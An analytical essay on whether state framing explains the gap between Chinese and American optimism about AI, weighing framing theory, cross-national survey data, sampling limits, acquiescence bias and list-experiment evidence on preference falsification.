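# How official framing shapes national publics' perceptions of AI risk

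## What official framing is and how it could change what people fear

In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 85% of Chinese respondents said that products using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% of Americans. A common explanation is that the Chinese Communist Party controls the country's main broadcaster and can silence critics, so people in China mostly hear the Party's account of AI, while Americans hear politicians, companies, scientists and journalists contradict one another. If this explains the gap, officials can do a good deal to raise or calm public fear of AI, and people who want public support for AI rules need to know how. But it may explain only a small part. Chinese respondents may have had better experiences with AI, or may be more inclined to agree with survey statements in general. To weigh these explanations, we first need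 to understand how a government's message could affect people's survey answers.

### Frames, cues and who sends them

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that gives some of its features more weight in a person's judgment. A television report on AI can focus on a hospital that reads scans faster or on a call centre that has dismissed its staff, and both reports may be accurate. A *framing effect* is the change in opinion that results from seeing one frame instead of another, or instead of none.

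*Official framing* is how a government, ruling party or state-controlled outlet presents AI. One example is the evening news on China Central Television, whose operator reports directly to the Party's Propaganda Department and which 55 to 60 million people watch each night, according to Pan, Shao and Xu in *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing* (2021). An American president's speech is also official framing, but its audience will soon hear the other party's reply. *Industry messaging* is what AI companies put out, from advertisements to testimony before legislators. The two often reach the same people in the same week, so it is hard to attribute a shift in opinion to either one.

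An *elite cue* is a signal of where a leader or party stands, which people use to decide where they stand. It need not contain any information about the issue itself. For example, "AI will shorten hospital queues" is a frame, while "the president supports AI" is a cue. Cues save effort because, according to *Public opinion and heuristic processing of source cues*, a reference to a prominent leader lets people apply their view of the leader to the issue. The same cue can therefore push two people's opinions apart if one of them dislikes the leader. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on American views of immigration, summarises earlier research finding that cues work best when the issue is complex, when people know little about politics or take little part in it, and when the leader seems to share their beliefs. AI is certainly complex, but it is less certain whether people rely on cues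 about it as heavily as they do on older political questions, and the research the paper summarises does not settle how much people use cues in general.

Most real messages do both. A minister who praises AI in medicine draws attention to medicine and shows where the government stands. A researcher can separate the two effects by keeping the words the same and changing the speaker, but a national survey doesn't allow this control.

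### Weights and evaluations

Pan and colleagues borrow a simple model of attitudes from social psychology. Any issue has several features. A person has an evaluation of each feature (how good or bad it seems) and gives each a weight (how much it counts). The attitude is the sum of the products:

attitude = (weight of feature 1 × evaluation of feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 × evaluation of feature 2) + …

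Framing changes the weights. Persuasion changes the evaluations.

A hypothetical respondent thinks about AI only in terms of cheaper medical care and lost jobs. She rates cheaper care at +4 and lost jobs at −5 on a scale from −5 to +5. The weights she gives the two features add up to 1.

| What she has been hearing | Medical care: weight × evaluation | Lost jobs: weight × evaluation | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
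| Mostly about hospitals | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 | +1.3 |
| Mostly about layoffs | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 × −5 = −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Mostly about layoffs, plus good evidence that most workers soon find new jobs | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 × −2 = −1.2 | +0.4 |

Her verdict reverses between the first row and the second, although she likes cheap medicine and dislikes unemployment as much as before. This is a pure framing effect. In the third row, the weights set by the layoff stories stay the same but she sees job loss as less bad, which is persuasion.

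The gap of 47 percentage points in the Ipsos figures does not by itself show that anyone's opinion moved far. Her break-even point is a weight of about 0.56 on medical care. If she starts at 0.6 and drops to 0.5, her answer reverses on a survey that asks only whether benefits outweigh drawbacks. If she starts at 0.9, the same drop leaves her answer unchanged. So a weak frame can produce a very large gap between two publics when many people are near their own break-even points, and a strong frame can produce almost no gap when few are.

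The women in the first and third rows also give the same answer to the general question. A follow-up question about job losses would distinguish them, since only the woman in the first row still thinks unemployment is terrible. Surveys about particular harms are therefore far more useful here than surveys about AI as a whole.

A feature counts only if it is in the person's memory, comes to mind, and seems relevant, so a frame can also introduce a feature that previously had a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues also concede that framing and persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because people's beliefs are often too vague or mixed to add up neatly. Separating them is even harder with risks, because the model has no separate term for how likely a harm is. A broadcast that never mentions layoffs may leave viewers thinking both that layoffs matter less and that they will not happen.

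### How a message becomes an answer

The weights need some mechanism behind them, and the most influential one comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller's starting point is that people rarely carry a fixed opinion on a specific issue. They put one together when someone asks, mostly from whatever is uppermost in their minds. Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* (2020), a lecture for an MIT course, sets out the process in steps that give the theory its name, receive-accept-sample:

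1. People *receive* messages. The more closely they follow an issue, the more messages reach them and the more they understand.
2. They *accept* or reject what they receive. Informed people turn away a message that clashes with their existing leanings. Uninformed people generally accept it, because they don't notice the clash.
3. When a question comes, they *sample*. They average over the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

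Someone who saw a news item about AI diagnosis last night and one about layoffs last year will answer a question about AI mainly from last night's item. Repeating a feature of AI every night keeps it easy to recall, which is one way it can gain weight in people's judgments.

In the second step, whether people resist a message depends on what they know as well as what they believe. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with state-owned companies. Someone who believes in market competition ought to object when the government starts shielding these companies from it. But if the broadcaster presents the change as a public welfare measure and never mentions efficiency, the viewer may not connect it to their belief in markets. Similarly, a person who dislikes surveillance might watch a cheerful report about smart traffic lights and object only if someone mentions the cameras.

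In an open media system, an opposition politician, a newspaper or an activist group usually tells people that their existing leanings apply to an official message, and those with the relevant leaning begin to resist it. A *mainstream consensus* exists when the public hears only one elite position, because rivals agree or because someone has silenced them. Governments can produce one by controlling outlets, co-opting or intimidating journalists, censoring, and flooding the public with other material. People keep their leanings under a consensus, but nobody tells them that those leanings apply.

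Pan and colleagues think such a condition extremely unlikely in a competitive media system. That seems right for a whole media environment, but the condition does occur on single issues. In the summer of 1971 Richard Nixon, who had opposed wage and price controls, announced them, and commentators of every political colour applauded. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of Zaller's 1992 book, reports that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly moved, and support among the public as a whole rose by about 10 points over the following weeks. For Republicans the speech was probably more of a cue than a frame, since it told them where their president now stood. The rise among the general public is much smaller than the 47-point gap between China and the United States,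 though one speech is a poor guide to what years of repetition could do.

The activists moved furthest because they were paying attention, which gives a way to recognise a consensus in survey data. When the public hears only one position, people who pay more attention hear more of the message without becoming more resistant to it, so the best-informed should be the most favourable. When elites disagree, the best-informed should split along party lines. American opinion often looks like the second case. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) used a 2008 survey of registered voters to show that the best-informed quarter held closely linked views on unrelated issues. In that group, 89% of those who did not favour pulling out of Iraq also did not favour government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who did favour pulling out. The two issues have no obvious logical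 connection, and Zaller suspects that people took both positions from leaders they trusted, though he admits that a single survey cannot rule out that they reasoned their way to them.

In the same essay, Zaller still defends the receive-accept-sample model but thinks the 1992 book exaggerated how much of public opinion the model covers. Some attitudes, such as the American hatred of taxes, are hard for leaders to shift, and leaders often choose not to try. Politicians also consider what the public will accept when they choose their messages. A government may therefore sound enthusiastic about AI partly because its citizens already are, so a match between official and public optimism does not show which came first.

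### Three routes to a survey result

Official framing could produce a hopeful survey in three quite different ways, and each leaves its own traces.

*It changes beliefs.* People come to weigh or evaluate AI differently, and their answers to interviewers are sincere. The natural test is to assign people at random to different frames and compare their answers. Pan and colleagues did this in China with videos on two older policy disputes, and opinions moved towards whichever position the video took. Such an experiment shows that frames can influence people who are exposed to them. To show that official framing had this effect outside the experiment, a researcher would need to see opinion move after the official message changed and not before, most of all among the people who saw most of it. It would also help if the new opinion showed up in behaviour.

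*It keeps rival messages out.* If framing works this way, the official message may persuade nobody, and people are hopeful because they have rarely heard a reason to worry. A well-made report about AI layoffs or a fatal accident should then lower support much more in China than in the United States, where most people have already seen such stories. Comparing Chinese citizens who read foreign news with those who don't is a weaker test, because people who seek out foreign news differ in other ways. Offering people access and seeing whether their views change isn't enough either, because censorship may in time remove the wish to look elsewhere, as Pan and colleagues note.

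Official framing may change only what people say about AI, not what they fear. A respondent who worries about AI may still give the approved answer because it seems safer, which researchers call *preference falsification*. One check is a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any individual revealing it. If the estimate is far higher than the share who express worry when asked directly, people are hiding their worry. This explanation assumes that criticizing AI feels risky, which is far from obvious. Pan and colleagues did not regard their questions, on state companies and a territorial dispute, as politically sensitive.

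People who aren't afraid to disagree with officials may still repeat an official position without caring much about it. Zaller (2012) reports the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that American partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller wonders whether such opinions are lip service. A list experiment wouldn't detect this, since these people aren't concealing anything. Researchers would have to watch whether people act on the opinion when doing so means spending money, changing their vote or giving up a convenient product.

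People who are unconcerned about AI because they lack information could change their minds quickly after one well-publicised disaster. A campaign for AI safety would not have to create worry among people who already feel it but don't say so.

### Which risk?

"AI risk" covers lost jobs, misinformation, accidents and loss of human control over AI systems, and a public can be alarmed about some of these but not others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used. People tend to welcome AI that assists human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it replaces judgment or threatens civil liberties. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found that Americans are more pessimistic than most other publics, particularly about AI's effect on disinformation and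 jobs. The survey question behind the 85% and 38% figures is about products, so a person could answer yes and still fear what more powerful systems might do.

Biały and colleagues also note that empirical studies almost never cover artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, even though worries about loss of control centre on it. This gap matters because official framing can probably influence opinion most on this subject. People can check a claim about jobs against their own workplace, and a worker who has watched colleagues leave has reason from experience to resist the official account. Hardly anyone can check a claim about losing control of advanced AI this way, so most people's views on it come from others.

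## Measuring how far national publics differ

Much of the evidence for comparing countries comes from four surveys. The 85% for China and 38% for the United States are from the 2026 round of the AI Monitor, which Ipsos runs every year. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) presents the results of a 2025 survey in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covers 47 countries. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, partly funded the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), an article for the news site POLITICO, describes the results of a poll in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First.

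| Survey | Date | Who took part | What it asked | China included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | March–April 2026 | 23,532 adults in 32 countries | Whether people agree that products and services using AI make them excited, make them nervous, and have more benefits than drawbacks | Yes |
| Pew | January–June 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 5,023 in the United States | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally | No |
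| Melbourne and KPMG | Published 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Many questions on trust in AI, its use and support for it at work | Yes |
| Public First | Published June 2026 | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | Whether AI will make things better or worse for the respondent, for society and for the next generation | No |

Answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Someone asked about AI products may think of a chatbot, while someone asked about AI in daily life may also think of an employer's hiring software, which isn't a product offered to them. Respondents to the Public First question make a forecast, and a person can feel uneasy about AI and still forecast that it will do society good.

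Pew and Public First did not survey China, so the comparison between China and the United States rests mainly on Ipsos. Ipsos' Chinese respondents are a *connected sample*, meaning they are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, so the 85% figure describes them better than it describes the country as a whole.

### Hope and fear are two scales

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a person can agree with both statements or with neither. Because the same people answered both questions, the two percentages determine the minimum share who gave each combination of answers.

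| Ipsos 2026, % | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous | Both, at least | Neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 40 | +43 | 23 | 0 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | +16 | 0 | 22 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | −31 | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | 26 | 67 | −41 | 0 | 7 |

Of every 100 Chinese respondents, 83 were excited and 40 were nervous, so between 23 and 40 were both. In Japan the two shares add up to only 78, so at least 22 in every 100 agreed with neither statement. Many Japanese respondents seem not to have strong feelings about AI products, which the +16 in the middle column does not show.

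China and the United States differ by 50 points on excitement about AI but by only 24 on nervousness. The Chinese public is not especially calm, since a smaller share of Japanese are nervous. If official framing is responsible for the difference between China and the United States, it has probably done more to make AI attractive than to make it seem safe. The 47-point gap on the question about benefits and drawbacks is therefore a misleading measure of how differently the two publics perceive risk, because that question combines hope and fear in a single answer.

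In South Korea 74% were excited, nine points fewer than in China. South Korea has opposition parties and a competitive press, so a public can become very enthusiastic about AI without a ruling party deciding what it hears. This does not show that official framing is weak, because an elected government can also promote AI. Britain, at 29%, is close to the United States and Canada.

India scores high on both nervousness and excitement about AI. Its nervousness, at 63%, is almost the same as America's. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while excitement rose by two. Reporting only excitement minus nervousness would have suggested that enthusiasm had fallen steeply, even though slightly more Indians were excited than the year before.

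Pew has people say which feeling is stronger, or that the two are equal, instead of letting them answer on two scales. The results for seven of the countries that Ipsos covers look very different.

| Pew 2025, % | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 |
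| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 |

Only 22% of South Koreans were mainly excited, and the highest figure in any of the 25 countries was 29%, in Israel. This is consistent with Ipsos' 74% for South Korea, because six in ten South Koreans told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, and most of them would presumably agree that AI products excite them. The order of these countries is more similar across the two surveys than the levels are. In both, North Americans are the most worried and South Koreans are far more positive.

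The results for India are harder to reconcile. Ipsos found 63% nervous, and Pew found only 19% mainly concerned. About a quarter of Pew's Indian respondents chose none of the three options. Pew interviewed Indians face to face across the country, and fewer than half of them had heard anything about AI, with only 14% having heard or read a lot. The internet-connected Indians whom Ipsos reached know much more about AI and have had more occasion to become nervous about it, so the two surveys' figures for India describe rather different populations.

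Survey results are only partly consistent with the common summary that rich countries worry about AI and poorer ones welcome it. Public First's results support it. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Americans and Canadians gave the most negative forecasts of AI's effect on society, followed by the French, British and Germans, while Nigerians gave the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. But in Pew's survey 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned, almost as many as in the United States and far more than in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are much richer than Brazil. The surveys asked different questions in different years, and perhaps reached different kinds of people, so it is unclear from them whether Brazilians are optimistic about AI. People in richer countries do tend to have heard more about it. Across the countries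 Pew surveyed, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

A gap of about 50 points can also occur within one country. In the United States, 73% of AI experts and 23% of the general public expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, according to a Pew survey cited by Stanford HAI. The experts were authors or presenters at AI conferences, so their work depends on the technology, but both groups live under the same government and can hear the same presidents. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 or over. These questions differ from the Ipsos ones, and AI researchers are not typical of the public. Still, the results show that opinion can differ greatly by occupation and age under a single official message, and two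 countries can also differ in their mix of occupations and ages.

### Jobs, the economy and other people

Ipsos also found that 52% of Chinese workers thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% of American workers. Yet 77% of Chinese respondents expected AI to help their country's economy, compared with 24% of Americans.

Some reasons to worry about jobs have evidently reached the Chinese public despite official framing. Half the workers in the sample had either heard that AI replaces workers or concluded it themselves. For comparison, a little over a third of workers across all countries in Ipsos' 2025 round thought replacement was at least somewhat likely.

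Official messages should influence answers about the national economy more than answers about one's own job, because workers can't check claims about the economy against their own experience. Chinese respondents are more hopeful by 53 points about the economy but gloomier by 27 points about their own jobs. Officials may have persuaded people about the part they could not observe. Alternatively, people who have lived through decades of rapid growth may assume that new technology makes the country richer, whatever it does to a particular worker. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

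The figures also don't measure how bad Chinese workers think replacement would be. Someone who expects to move to another post in the same firm and someone who expects to be out of work for a year both count towards the 52%. In the attitude model's terms, people in the two countries could expect the same event but evaluate it quite differently.

Americans tend to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but not to take their own. In the Pew data in the AI Index, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more, but only a quarter thought they were likely to lose their own job within five years. *What does the public think about AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's review of surveys, describes the same pattern more widely. Most people in North America and Europe do not expect AI to replace them in the coming years, but people generally think it is more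 likely to raise unemployment than to lower it.

Chinese respondents also expect more practical help from AI. In 2025, 78% thought it would cut the time they need to get things done, against an average of 56% across the countries in the Ipsos survey. Experience at work may lie behind both this answer and the expectation of losing one's job, since people who see AI speed up their own work may well wonder how many workers their employer needs. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, more than 80% of employees in China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Some of this difference comes from the sample, which overrepresents young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, although Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries hold after the researchers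 control for age and education.

Two surveys published five days apart in September 2026 show how much the choice of question can affect whether the public appears positive or negative about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) summarised Pew's results from 37 countries as pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported the later survey, in which the American polling company Gallup found that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. The two findings are compatible, because a person can like using AI and still expect other people to lose their jobs to it.

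Gallup and Pew both found more worry in the West or in richer countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, singled out Western countries for high levels of worry in the Gallup data. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, noted that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries. These findings agree with Public First's. China fits the pattern only in part, since its workers expect to lose their jobs but its public is still hopeful.

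### The jump in 2023 and what came after

The Ipsos series began in 2022. The table shows its averages across countries beside U.S. figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | Ipsos average: nervous, % | Ipsos average: more benefits than drawbacks, % | Pew, US: more concerned than excited, % | Pew, US: more excited than concerned, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
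| 2022 | 39 | 52 | 38 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 10 |
| 2024 | 50 | 55 | 51 | 11 |
| 2025 | 52 | 59 | 50 | 10 |

Nervousness rose by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 Ipsos surveys, then hardly changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass public, at the end of November 2022. The Ipsos average alone would be weak evidence of a real change, because the countries surveyed vary from year to year. But Pew, which asks the same question in one country each time, found that concern rose by 14 points over the same period, after rising only from 37% to 38% the year before.

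The jump is evidence against explaining public fear entirely by official messages, because a rise in the average across so many countries is hard to attribute to any one government's actions. A product that anybody could try, together with worldwide news coverage of it, seems a much more likely cause, though two surveys a year apart can't show whether people reacted to the product or to the coverage.

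Hope also rose, but more slowly. The average share who saw more benefits than drawbacks went from 52% to 59% over the same four rounds. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain, so China's lead over Germany was three points larger in 2022 than in 2025. If Chinese officials created this lead, they did so through how they presented AI or technology before ChatGPT, not through the campaigns of the last few years.

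In Public First's polls, Americans' views of AI's effect on society changed little between 2024 and 2025, then worsened in 2026. In 2024, 39% said AI would make things better and 34% said worse. The figures were 40% and 36% in 2025, and 31% and 40% in 2026. The decline was largest among Americans aged 18 to 24, among whom optimists led by four points in 2025 and pessimists led by 13 a year later. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a fall among Britons of the same age, from a net positive score of 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

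Pew found almost no change over the same year. In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 Americans, which had a margin of error of 1.8 points, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). The form of the question may explain this, because a person who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 and has since become much more worried gives the same answer as before. Public First's question registers a change when someone stops expecting good results for society, even if that person was already uneasy. Neither series measures how strongly people feel, so neither would show concern growing stronger among people who already have it.

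Americans have also become less hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives, but from a higher starting point. The share who expected AI to improve their own lives exceeded the pessimistic share by 15 points in 2024 and by 5 in 2026. For the next generation, the balance fell from +10 points to −4. As with jobs, Americans are more worried about other people than about themselves.

### Losing control of AI

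The figures so far concern products, daily life, jobs and the economy. Safety advocates worry at least as much about people losing control of advanced AI systems or AI causing human extinction, but international surveys contain little data on either.

Neither Public First nor Ipsos has Chinese and American answers to the same question about losing control of AI. Public First comes closest, but China was not one of its 15 countries. Just over a third of its respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Zhang and Johnson list loss of human control over advanced systems among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse. Many respondents described situations in which AI "takes control", so the fear is not confined to specialists. Among Americans, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses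 ranked above loss of control. Ipsos does include China, but it asks about products, jobs and the economy.

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online index of 1,785 survey questions about AI from 50 countries, contains few that can be compared across countries. It groups questions of similar meaning. The group on concern about extinction has three questions, all from one country, and 54% agreed. The group on whether people see extinction as a real risk has five questions from two countries, and 28% agreed. Even the group on concern about job losses covers only two countries. This is partly because pollsters tend to write their own questions, so few match closely enough to group. The 54% and 28% figures also measure different opinions, since a person can reasonably be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely.

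So the evidence is thinnest on the risk where official framing probably matters most. The jobs figures are a reason not to guess what Chinese people think about that risk, because inferring Chinese workers' expectations from their country's 85% would have given a badly wrong answer.

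## Checking what the survey answers mean

Some of the 47-point gap between China and the United States in Ipsos' survey may come from the survey itself. The Chinese respondents may not represent the country. They may also agree more readily with any statement, keep their doubts to themselves, or mean something different when they say that AI has benefits. None of these explanations would show that officials had made anyone less afraid of AI, so it helps to know how much of the gap each could account for.

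### Who answered

Ipsos (2026) treats its American, Japanese and South Korean samples as representative, but calls those from mainland China, India, Indonesia and several other countries "connected". The Chinese sample therefore includes few rural or poor people. If they are less hopeful about AI than city professionals, the 85% figure is too high for China as a whole.

China's figure of 85% is unlikely to be 47 points too high, which is how far it exceeds America's 38%. If the sample represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half thought that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would still be 42.5%. If 60% of the other half agreed, it would be 72.5%. Both estimates assume that the sample represents its own half accurately. That may be too generous, because people who join online survey panels are probably keener on technology than their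 neighbours.

A better check is to compare Chinese and Americans of similar standing. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online poll by a public relations firm, covered about 1,000 people in each of five countries. It asked whether "people like me" were more likely to be left behind by generative AI or to gain greatly from it. Overall, 26% of Chinese and 54% of Americans expected to be left behind.

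| Expect people like them to be left behind, % | Lowest-income quarter | Middle half | Highest-income quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 25 | 21 |
| United States | 65 | 50 | 47 |
| Difference | 29 | 25 | 26 |

Poorer people are more pessimistic in both China and the United States, so a sample with too few of them understates a country's pessimism. But the gap between the countries is about the same at every income level, and the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents was less pessimistic than the richest quarter of Americans. Even if every Chinese adult answered like the poorest quarter, the pessimistic share in China would rise only from 26% to 36%.

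The highest and lowest income groups contain only about 250 people each, so their margin of error is roughly six points. Edelman also ranked incomes among its own online respondents, which leaves out villagers who never answer online polls. People who are online don't always like AI more. The Indians Ipsos surveyed online seemed more worried than those Pew interviewed face to face.

### The habit of agreeing

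Some people agree with survey statements whatever they say, out of politeness, haste or indifference. This habit is called *acquiescence*, and Ipsos' questions are open to it because they ask people to agree or disagree. If a share *h* of respondents always agrees, and a share *t* of the others sincerely agrees, then

observed share = h + (1 − h) × t

A person who agrees with everything would also agree that AI products make them nervous, and only 40% of Chinese respondents did, so *h* can't be more than 40%. If *h* were 40%, the share of the other respondents who sincerely see more benefits than drawbacks would be (85 − 40) / 60, or 75%. That is still 37 points above the American figure, and correcting the American figure for the same habit would only lower it. So this kind of acquiescence explains at most 10 of the 47 points, and probably far fewer, since *h* would reach 40% only if every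 nervous Chinese respondent was agreeing by habit.

The habit of agreeing can't explain why excitement exceeds nervousness in China either, because people who habitually agree add equally to both. A country where the habit is strong might look like Thailand, where Ipsos found 77% excited and 61% nervous. Those two shares add up to more than China's, but excitement leads by only 16 points, compared with 43 in China.

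People may also have a habit of agreeing only with favourable statements, which the nervousness question would not reveal. In the Ipsos data, 69% of Chinese respondents trust people not to discriminate and 80% trust AI not to. They evidently distinguished between the two, but both figures are high. Edelman found a similar pattern when it asked whom people trust to tell the truth about generative AI. The Chinese figures for 11 kinds of people, from friends and scientists to chief executives and online influencers, were all between 80% and 88%. The American figures ranged from 71% for friends and family to 27% for chief executives and influencers. I doubt that Chinese people trust influencers almost as much as their own families on this subject. Many of them probably just chose from the upper part of the scale.

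A forced choice avoids much of the problem, because neither option is "agree". Edelman gave respondents several pairs of predictions about generative AI.

| Chose the hopeful prediction, % | China | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will help with energy use and climate change | 76 | 50 | 26 |
| People like me will gain greatly | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| Most people's work lives will improve | 71 | 40 | 31 |
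| Mental health will improve | 74 | 39 | 35 |
| It will help bridge social divides | 74 | 34 | 40 |
| It will lift people out of poverty | 73 | 33 | 40 |

The differences are smaller than 47 points but still large. The Chinese answers are also very similar, between 71% and 76% on subjects as different as climate change and mental health. Respondents seem to have been expressing a general attitude to AI more than judging each prediction. Fewer of them, 61%, thought business leaders would be honest with employees about job cuts caused by AI, though that was double the American 30%.

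Translation and differences in familiarity with AI can also distort comparisons between countries. Lau and Nugroho note in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear and relevant in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. Forced-choice questions don't prevent this confusion.

### Saying what seems safe

A list experiment can detect preference falsification because it asks people only how many items on a list apply to them, without asking about the sensitive item directly. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, analysed a list experiment from a 2015 survey of Chinese households. Interviewers asked a random subset of respondents how many of four groups they trusted: doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. They asked the rest the same question with county or district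 officials added to the list.

Suppose the people with the short list trust 3.00 groups on average and those with the long list 3.23. Because chance decided who got which list, the extra 0.23 must come from the officials, so about 23% of people trust them. No individual has revealed anything, since a person who answers "four" may be leaving out the officials or the lawyers. (Someone who trusts all five, or none, does give themselves away, so researchers choose items that few people would accept or reject together.)

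The estimate in the real survey was 23%. In a separate national survey a year earlier, 38% of people expressed trust in the same officials when interviewers asked directly. Other list experiments in China have found overstatement ranging from small to very large.

| What people said they trusted or supported | Survey | Asked directly, % | List experiment, % | Overstatement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
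| Central government | 2012–13, face to face | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| County or district officials | 2014–15, face to face | 38 | 23 | 14 |
| Local government | 2018, online | 72 | 67 | 5 |
| Central government | 2018, online | 90 | 77 | 14 |
| Ending the presidential term limit | 2018, online | 60 | 37 | 23 |
| Xi Jinping's leadership | 2020, online | about 95 | 65–70 | 25–30 |

The 2018 figures are from *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022), which surveyed 1,602 people soon after China abolished the term limit. Respondents overstated their views more on more sensitive subjects. List experiments are noisy, though, and some respondents misunderstand them. Others may suspect surveillance even when they only give a number, in which case the true overstatement is larger.

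Even the largest discount in the table, 30 points, would leave 55% of Chinese respondents seeing more benefits than drawbacks, 17 points above the American figure. The right discount for AI is probably much smaller, because Chinese respondents often give unfavorable answers about AI. Half the Chinese workers in Ipsos' survey expected AI to take their jobs. Of the Chinese respondents who told Edelman they trust AI, 85% said it was being forced on them. Edelman left government leaders and regulators off its Chinese list of people to trust, but it asked about AI itself quite freely.

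I would not set the discount at zero, because party leaders treat AI as central to the country's modernisation and respondents can easily guess the approved answer. Respondents may also have motives other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who take most care to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Someone could exaggerate their liking for AI for the same reason, to avoid seeming backward. My guess is that the discount is closer to the 5 points for local government than to the 23 for the term limit, but only a list experiment about AI would settle it. Researchers could ask people how many of the following worry them: food prices, exam pressure, noisy neighbours and, for half of the sample, AI.

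Preference falsification also makes the problem with connected samples worse. In the 2018 data, people with high incomes overstated their trust in government, while people with low incomes did not. Li and colleagues likewise found overstatement in every group except the poorest fifth. Ipsos' Chinese sample therefore overrepresents the people most likely to give the approved answer.

When people misreport their views, researchers can also draw the wrong conclusions about who likes AI and why. Li and colleagues found that people with health insurance or a pension seemed to trust local officials more when interviewers asked directly, but the link disappeared in the list experiment. A researcher might similarly find that heavy viewers of state television are more favorable toward AI and conclude that the broadcasts persuaded them, when those viewers are just more willing to give the approved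 answer. Surveying the same people over time helps somewhat, provided each person's tendency to misreport stays the same.

### The last bus

Respondents may also answer sincerely without meaning that they look forward to AI. Zilan Qian argues in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that much of China's apparent enthusiasm is a fear of being left behind, which Qian traces to the layoffs of the 1990s.

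The Chinese government was then exposing state enterprises to market competition, and more than 24 million workers in the state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many also lost the housing, medical care and pension that state employers typically provided. Meanwhile, the south-east coast was booming. People saw the same reforms ruin some neighbours and enrich others, and many concluded that those who failed had not tried hard enough. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting state of mind a "last bus" mentality, in which each new opportunity looks like the final one. Qian's examples include learning English, then coding, and then AI in 2023, when more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary courses.

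On this account, a person who calls AI beneficial may mean what a parent in 2001 meant by calling English beneficial, that nobody can do without it. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, and that one person can feel both enthusiasm and this sense of necessity. But questions about "benefits" or "trust" can't separate the two.

If Qian is right, official framing may have worked differently from what the survey suggests. Officials have long presented economic and technological change as inevitable, and a state newspaper wrote in 2019 that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye." Such messages could make people adopt AI quickly without making them feel safe. They also give officials limited control over how people adopt it. In 2026 people queued to install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones despite several state warnings about its security.

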